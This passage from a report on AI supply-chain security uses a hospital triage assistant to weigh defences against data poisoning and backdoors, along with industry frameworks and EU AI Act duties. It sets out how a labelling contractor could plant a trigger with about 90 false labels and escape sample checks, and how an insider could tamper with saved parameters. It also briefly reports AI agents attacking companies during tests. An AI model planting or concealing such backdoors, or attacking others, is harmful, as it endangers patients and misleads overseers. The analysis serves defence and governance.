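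OWASP suggests that data quality control "may be more suitable for the deployer" when someone else manages the training data. This advice fits poorly with the rest of the catalogue. The hospital cannot filter data it never receives, so the advice makes sense only if the deployer sees the data before training, for example if the hospital supplied the 20,000 cases and could check the contractor's labels before the vendor used them.

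### Four controls in the hospital case

The table shows who can apply and check four controls on the triage assistant. It also shows what nobody can establish about those controls for this kind of language model.

| Control | Who can apply it | Who can check it | What nobody can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The laboratory, for pretraining data; the vendor, for the 20,000 cases | Anyone with access to the data and to records of what the filter removed | That no poison got through |
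| Distortion | The laboratory and the vendor, each for its own training data | Anyone who can compare the data before and after, or repeat the training with a planted trigger | That it would break an unknown attacker's trigger |
| Adversarial training | The laboratory and the vendor; the hospital, if it gets the model files and can train | Anyone with permission to attack the finished model | That no better attack exists |
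| Repair | The vendor; the hospital, if it gets the model files; the laboratory, for the base model | Anyone who can query the model and knows the trigger | That it removed a backdoor nobody has found |

The vendor could inspect the laboratory's pretraining data only if the laboratory had published it, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Even then, the vendor would find any planted document too late to filter it out before pretraining.

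The vendor can check the contractor's labels by asking independent doctors to relabel a random sample. Suppose that 90 of the 20,000 labels are false, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The probability that a sample of $s$ cases contains none of them is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{20{,}000}\right)^{90}$$

If the doctors relabel 200 cases, the chance that they see no false labels is about 40%. They would have to relabel about 650 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They might then mistake it for an ordinary disagreement about urgency, and most of the other false labels would still be in the dataset.

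Distortion may not help against this contractor either. A contractor who controls only the labels cannot add a strange phrase to the cases, but can choose a phrase they already contain, such as the name of a common drug, and label the emergencies that mention it as minor. Rewriting the cases would leave the false labels in place, and the vendor cannot delete the drug's name without losing information the assistant needs.

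Adversarial training is the easiest of the four controls to check from outside, because a tester can measure its effect by attacking the finished model. The hospital can hire a tester if the vendor allows it, and should not rely on the laboratory's own results, because the vendor's fine-tuning may have weakened the laboratory's safeguards. The tester needs new attacks, because replaying old ones made Gemini 2.5 look much more resistant than it was.

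When the laboratory releases a repaired base model, the repair does not reach the assistant until the vendor fine-tunes and deploys the new version. If the contractor's labels were the problem, the vendor can fine-tune the base model again without those labels, but only if it still has the cases. A careful vendor may already have deleted them, because patient records are sensitive and the OWASP AI Exchange lists short retention of sensitive data as a control. The hospital and the vendor therefore need to agree in advance how long to keep the training data and who may read it.

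### How two industry frameworks divide the work

Two industry bodies, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Cloud Security Alliance, have published frameworks that assign security work to roles. CoSAI's framework has eight roles and a rule that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the five roles in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix as model provider, orchestration service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider.

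The organisations in the hospital case fit these roles roughly as follows:

| Organisation | Role in CoSAI's framework | Role in the AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Model provider | Model provider |
| Labelling contractor | Data provider | None of its own |
| Vendor | Model provider, application developer and model server | Model provider and application provider |
| Hospital | User and governance | AI customer |

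CoSAI describes its framework as a way to decide who is accountable, to be used alongside lists of controls. The Matrix is one such list. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counts 243 controls in 18 domains and explains that the Matrix marks who typically owns each one, with some belonging to the model provider and others shared. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists separate controls for data provenance, for preventing and detecting data poisoning, and for checking data integrity.

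CoSAI gives model providers more responsibility than OWASP does. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a company's chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the base model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and restricting access to the data, and the company is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could access. By the same reasoning, the model provider would be accountable for poisoned data in its pretraining set. But the framework is voluntary, so it has little force against a provider that has not agreed to it.

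CoSAI's rule works well when everybody knows which activity failed. But a backdoor in the triage assistant could come from the laboratory's data, the contractor's labels or the vendor's training code, and the finished parameters contain no record of which. The rule makes each party accountable for its own activity, so it then provides no way to choose between them. The hospital can avoid this problem by making the vendor accountable to it for the whole model, wherever a fault began. The vendor can then try to recover its losses from the contractor or the laboratory.

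The frameworks also treat the contractor differently. CoSAI makes data providers responsible for the quality of their data, so the contractor would check its own labels. This may catch honest mistakes but not sabotage, so the vendor still needs an independent check. The Matrix has no data provider role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to review the model provider's contracts with outside data suppliers, which leaves the vendor to manage the contractor. That suits the hospital better, since it has no contract with the contractor and may not know its name.

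The hospital's duties are mostly to obtain and read evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to get the provider's audit report or certification, check it for gaps that matter for their use, and raise any concerns. The Alliance's role definitions also make customers responsible for controls within their own organisations.

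CoSAI's earlier paper, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), divides duties according to where the model runs. If the hospital ran the assistant in its own data centre, it would have to verify the whole supply chain. If it rented cloud servers, the cloud company would look after the hardware and the hospital would configure the software. With a managed service, the vendor hosts and tunes the model, and the hospital controls little more than its network settings and who may log in.

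### Evidence a buyer can ask for

The supply-chain paper recommends that model makers keep a manifest of their training data that records each source's exact version, origin, checksums and token count, and every change made during cleaning. The maker should also record how heavily it weighted each source, because an insider could strengthen an attack just by increasing the share of a compromised source. CoSAI wants the same records for fine-tuning and validation data, so that outsiders can audit them.

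A manifest, like other records of origin, helps trace a poisoned source once somebody has discovered it, but cannot show that a source is harmless. OWASP also warns that suppliers may provide false or incomplete records, and that trust in a long supply chain often remains probabilistic.

Buyers can ask for detailed results of poisoning tests, since a statement that the tests took place is of little use without them. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a model provider's security testing covers poisoning and that the provider deals with what it finds. The hospital could ask the vendor to plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the 20,000 cases, fine-tune the model with and without its defences, and report the attack success rate and clean accuracy each time. This is practical for fine-tuning, but the laboratory could not repeat a pretraining run for each customer and would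 have to use smaller models.

Access records can help detect tampering that doesn't involve the training data. CoSAI describes an insider who alters a recently saved copy of the parameters during a long training run, then forces the run to restart from that copy. The data manifest would not reveal the change, but a log of who wrote to the storage, or a signature on each saved copy, might expose it. The paper recommends that buyers ask for evidence of access controls and of alerts for unusual activity. A vendor may not want to show customers its raw logs, but could let an outside auditor read them.

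Auditors can check the other evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for independent audits of model providers at least once a year, covering their training environments and data pipelines. Auditors should compare the provider's list of models with its training logs to find any omissions, then examine a sample to see whether staff followed the security procedures. They should also obtain existing reports, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a service company's controls worked over a period of time. The guidelines call for these reports only "if available". The Security Boulevard opinion article *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that model companies should be required to produce something equivalent.

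The hospital should read an audit's scope before its conclusion, since an audit of the vendor's office network provides no evidence about how the vendor trains its model. Even an audit with the right scope may show only that the vendor ran a filter, not that the filter catches well-hidden poison. The evidence also applies only to the version examined. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, even a small change to a model or prompt can invalidate earlier results, so the hospital needs new evidence whenever the vendor retrains the assistant.

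### What makers disclose and what contracts can add

Most buyers will get less than this. The OWASP AI Exchange describes providers as "typically not very open" about their security measures and hopes that regulation will change this. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies are also reticent about their filters for pretraining data. The Allen Institute is an exception.

Makers have disclosed more about adversarial training, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI for GPT-5.6. This may be partly because outsiders can test a finished model's resistance to manipulated inputs anyway, but only the maker can report on most of its training data.

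A contract can require a vendor to disclose more. OWASP suggests that agreements cover where the data came from, the supplier's security practices, and who is liable if a model is compromised or misdescribed. It also recommends assessing whether a supplier cooperates with audits and reports incidents. The hospital's contract could usefully require the vendor to notify it before changing the base model or retraining the assistant, and to pass on any warning from the laboratory.

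A contract can settle who agrees to apply a control and who pays if the control fails, but it cannot make anyone able to apply it. The vendor's promise that the pretraining data is clean is only as good as its evidence from the laboratory and its ability to pay compensation. A vendor that downloaded the model for free has little bargaining power over the laboratory and may get no evidence at all. In a more honest contract, the vendor would promise what it can do, such as checking the contractor's labels and testing the finished assistant, and state that nobody has verified the pretraining data.

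### When a supplier will not say

If a supplier does not explain how it deals with a risk, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends that the buyer ask. If the answer is still unclear, the buyer can accept the risk, add its own mitigations or avoid the supplier.

Whether to accept the risk depends partly on what an attacker would gain. The Exchange describes a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients normally have no reason to want a wrong diagnosis, but one who hoped for compensation might. In the hospital case, patients who want to be seen sooner have an obvious motive to exaggerate or manipulate what they type. Fewer people would want to plant a backdoor that delays treatment, but the harm could be much worse. The hospital might accept the first risk, because people also exaggerate to nurses, but not the second.

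The hospital can add some mitigations without the vendor's help. A nurse could assess every patient, and the assistant could be allowed to raise the nurse's rating but not lower it. A backdoor then could not make the hospital treat an emergency as minor, though it could still delay a patient by moving others ahead in the queue. The hospital could also keep the assistant away from systems it does not need, such as the prescription system. Insurance or a warranty might cover the hospital's costs but would not protect the patient.

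If the hospital decides not to buy, it can choose a more open supplier or do without the assistant. The Exchange points out that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all its risks. Training a large model from scratch is unrealistic for a hospital because it can cost millions of dollars and requires a great deal of data and expertise. The hospital could fine-tune an open-weight model itself. It would then control the 20,000 cases and their labels, but would still depend on the laboratory to have filtered the pretraining data.

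## What laws and official standards require

A law can make a supplier act even when its customers have too little bargaining power to require it by contract. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. In the hospital case, the laboratory is the provider of a model, the vendor is the provider of a system and the hospital is a deployer.

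Four provisions matter most for training-time controls:

| Provision | Does it name poisoning or adversarial examples? | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | Both | Providers of high-risk systems | Resilience, through whatever measures are appropriate | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 25(4) | Neither | Those providers and their suppliers | A written agreement on information, access and help | The same dates |
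| Article 53 | Neither | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation and a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Neither, though it requires adversarial testing | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

None of them tells a provider to filter data, distort it or train on adversarial examples.

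### Resilience in high-risk systems

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or the triage of emergency patients, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

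This wording gives the provider a lot of choice. It could filter its training data, or monitor the finished system and retrain it after an attack. But filtering has to happen before the model trains on the data, so a provider that considers it only after development has to train again. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also warns that providers will find it harder to compile technical documentation after development than during it.

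In the EU AI Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with pretrained components that a developer then uses in training, whereas NIST uses the term for an attacker's direct control of the model's parameters. Under the Act's definition, a vendor that builds on a laboratory's base model has to consider the risk that the model contains a backdoor. The vendor can test the base model, try to repair it or choose another.

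Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. It does not require them to declare an attack success rate, so the declared accuracy could be correct even if the model has a backdoor. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares Articles 15 and 55 with machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings in both. Its analysis is meant to help the people who write standards and benchmarks.

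A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act. Its explanatory recitals limit this treatment to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. A buyer should therefore check whether the declaration covers poisoning or only ordinary software security.

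Article 15 doesn't directly cover the systems that read road signs in cars. The Act leaves vehicles to separate legislation, and the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to that legislation "in due course". The Omnibus extended this arrangement to machinery.

The Omnibus does mention training-time measures for a different problem, AI-generated intimate images of people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce either if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A recital gives data cleaning and refusal training as examples, alongside runtime filters.

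### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Providers of high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

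A vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a private clinic could buy a triage assistant in 2029 that the vendor had designed and first sold in 2027. Neither the article on older systems nor its recital specifies whether retraining on new cases counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline would cover an assistant designed for public hospitals if the law treats those hospitals as public authorities.

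The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit the application of several articles, including 15 and 25, as long as overall protection does not fall. A provider of AI for medical devices therefore can't yet be sure which rules will apply to it.

### What suppliers must share

Article 25(4) deals with how a vendor gets evidence from the laboratory. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with an AI model, tool, service, component or process to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 version added the words "AI model".

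Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such an agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. This exclusion suggests that publishing a model for anybody to download can count as supplying it, because otherwise the exclusion would hardly be needed. On that reading, the laboratory must make an agreement with the vendor even though it gives its model away. The vendor could then argue that it needs the laboratory's filtering records to decide which measures against poisoning are appropriate.

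The exception still covers much of what goes into a model. An openly licensed sign classifier is not a general-purpose model, so its maker owes a car-park operator or a camera company nothing under this paragraph. The paragraph does not list datasets among the things supplied. Even if a court treated a dataset as a "component", the exception would apply whenever the publisher used an open licence, so a company that trains on a free image collection probably has no right to ask how its publisher checked it. The labelling contractor in the hospital case more clearly has duties under the paragraph, because it sells the vendor a service.

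The Omnibus made breaches of this paragraph punishable by fines but does not say what an adequate agreement contains. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still writing guidelines in June 2026 on how responsibilities divide along the chain.

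### General-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 apply to models such as the laboratory's, whatever people later use them for. Article 53 requires the provider to supply documentation to companies that build on its model. According to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), the provider must also keep this documentation up to date and show it to the authorities on request. An annex to the Act lists the origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it among the required contents, which is the closest these duties come to covering data filtering.

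Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on enforcement, reports that some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. All providers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. If the laboratory's model is exempt, the vendor may learn from the summary that the laboratory used a source later found to be compromised, but it would have to rely on Article 25(4) to find out how the laboratory cleaned the data.

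The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, in models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, an organised search for weaknesses and possible misuse. They can meet this duty without adversarial training, since they can address the problems they find with a runtime filter. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. This should make it harder for an intruder to alter stored data or parameters, but it does not address documents that were already poisoned when the developer downloaded them.

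The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding information requests that the AI Office sent in late August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has since named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies. Companies with inadequate precautions face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it is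 building secure environments where it can test models itself.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that a request does not establish a breach. The security requests followed incidents in which AI agents attacked other companies during tests. Those requests could still produce information on how developers protect their training systems, but none of these reports mentions poisoned data.

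### When a deployer that fine-tunes becomes a provider

An organisation that fine-tunes a bought model has to determine separately whether it has become the provider of a general-purpose model and whether it has become the provider of a high-risk system.

The Act itself does not settle the question about the model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, so the Commission has filled the gap with guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if

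$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model that its maker trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as for Olmo 3. If it uses 20,000 cases of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 30 million tokens. The threshold is about 2 trillion, or roughly 65,000 times as many.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the threshold as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a company would have to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens to reach the lower threshold, which hardly any deployer will do.

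The amount of computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to the risk of poisoning. Fine-tuning on 90 poisoned samples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor. This would take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for a company to become the model's provider, so a company could introduce a backdoor by accident without becoming the provider.

The question about the system depends on what the organisation does with it. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the formal check before sale) and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For the hospital, this probably works out as follows:

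| What the hospital does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's triage assistant as supplied | Deployer |
| Fine-tunes it on local cases in a way the vendor's assessment had planned for | Deployer |
| Fine-tunes it in an unplanned way that affects its accuracy or security | Provider |
| Puts its own name on the assistant | Provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Uses a general chatbot to triage patients | Provider, because it has changed the purpose |
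| Builds an assistant from an open-weight model for its own use | Provider |

A provider must manage the system's risks, document it, assess its conformity and register it before use. Article 15(5) then also applies to the hospital, even for backdoors in a base model it did not train. A deployer's duties mainly concern use, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system.

These rules discourage the hospital from making its own repairs to the vendor's assistant. If the hospital suspects a backdoor and prunes or retrains the assistant, it may change the system's accuracy or security in a way the vendor did not plan for, and so become the system's provider. Asking the vendor to make the repair avoids this. Adding a runtime control, such as having a nurse check every rating, should also avoid it in most cases.

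When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role but must help the new one. Under the 2026 text, it must provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a general chatbot may therefore have the full duties of a provider but no right to the chatbot company's help, at least under this provision.

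### Codes, guidance and draft standards

The documents below bind nobody by themselves, although a buyer can write any of them into a contract.

| Document | What it covers | Controls or outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | Poisoning by name, and adversarial attacks in general | Mostly outcomes and record-keeping |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard based on the UK code | The same | The same |
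| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Poisoning and evasion in detail | Describes controls but requires none |
| *AI Data Security* (2025), by US agencies and partners abroad | Poisoned data | Recommends specific controls |
| Australian guide to AI supply chains (2025) | Poisoning and evasion | Recommends specific controls |

The UK code divides duties mainly between developers, system operators and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. Anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer, including a hospital that fine-tunes one, however small the change. The code says developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so they should record where they got the data and how they used it. Keeping these records is more realistic than guaranteeing clean data, but it helps mainly with tracing an attack afterwards. An organisation that chooses a poorly documented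 model must be able to justify the choice.

NIST's taxonomy describes most mitigations as empirical, meaning that they have been tested in experiments but not proven to stop future attacks. It also warns that developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a model more robust.

Government guidance tends to be more confident. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends checksums and signatures, records of origin, and anomaly detection to remove suspicious samples before training. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends ensembles, pruning, fine-tuning and adversarial training, the last partly because it "strengthens [the model's] resistance to poisoned data". The directorate does not qualify this claim, although Weng and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial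 training made planted trigger patches far more effective. A company that follows the guidance should test for this effect.

The guide also suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes a model's components and build instructions so that users can recreate the model and compare checksums. This would reveal tampering with the finished parameters. But users would have to repeat the training run to check a large language model, and the comparison would miss poisoned data among the published components, because rebuilding from them would produce the same poisoned model.

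Standards may eventually be more specific. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set for the AI Act. Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2026, Data Protection Report found that the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was only a draft for public comment and that most of the others were still in preparation. ETSI's standard is not part of this set, so following it does not bring the same presumption.

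ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It would advise developers on training-time controls but would not require anyone to apply them. OWASP's catalogue describes several of these controls, including deliberately distorting training data, as not yet covered by ISO/IEC standards. That description could become out of date because the new guidance covers the same threats.
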